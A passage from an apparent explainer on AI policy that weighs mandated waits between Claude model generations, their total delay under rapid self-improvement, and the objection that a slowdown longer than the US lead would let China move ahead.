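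Häggström supposes that six more generations of Claude would follow once AI began to improve itself rapidly. Six waits of 14 days would total 12 weeks. Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two, if developers used it well, could greatly reduce the risk. The waits he proposes for the law are longer, at 60 to 90 days, so six would total 12 to 18 months. The real delay would be shorter in both cases, since a company could continue its research with older models while it waited.

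Amodei calls the 14-day wait an experiment and a first small step, and still considers a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks developers can build AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

### The objection that China would take the lead

Longer waits make the objection about China harder to answer. Amodei himself wrote in September that companies in democratic countries can slow down only by as much as they lead their Chinese rivals. If they slowed down more than that, he expected projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party to move ahead and endanger national security.

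A 14-day wait is much shorter than the American lead of roughly three months over the best Chinese open-weight model, but a delay of 12 to 18 months would be several times longer than that lead.

Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back. Amodei supports three bills to tighten chip controls. Tighter controls could lengthen the American lead and so allow a longer slowdown, but they would give the Chinese government less reason to join one. Without China's participation, the plan would probably allow a slowdown of months rather than the year or two that Amodei wanted.
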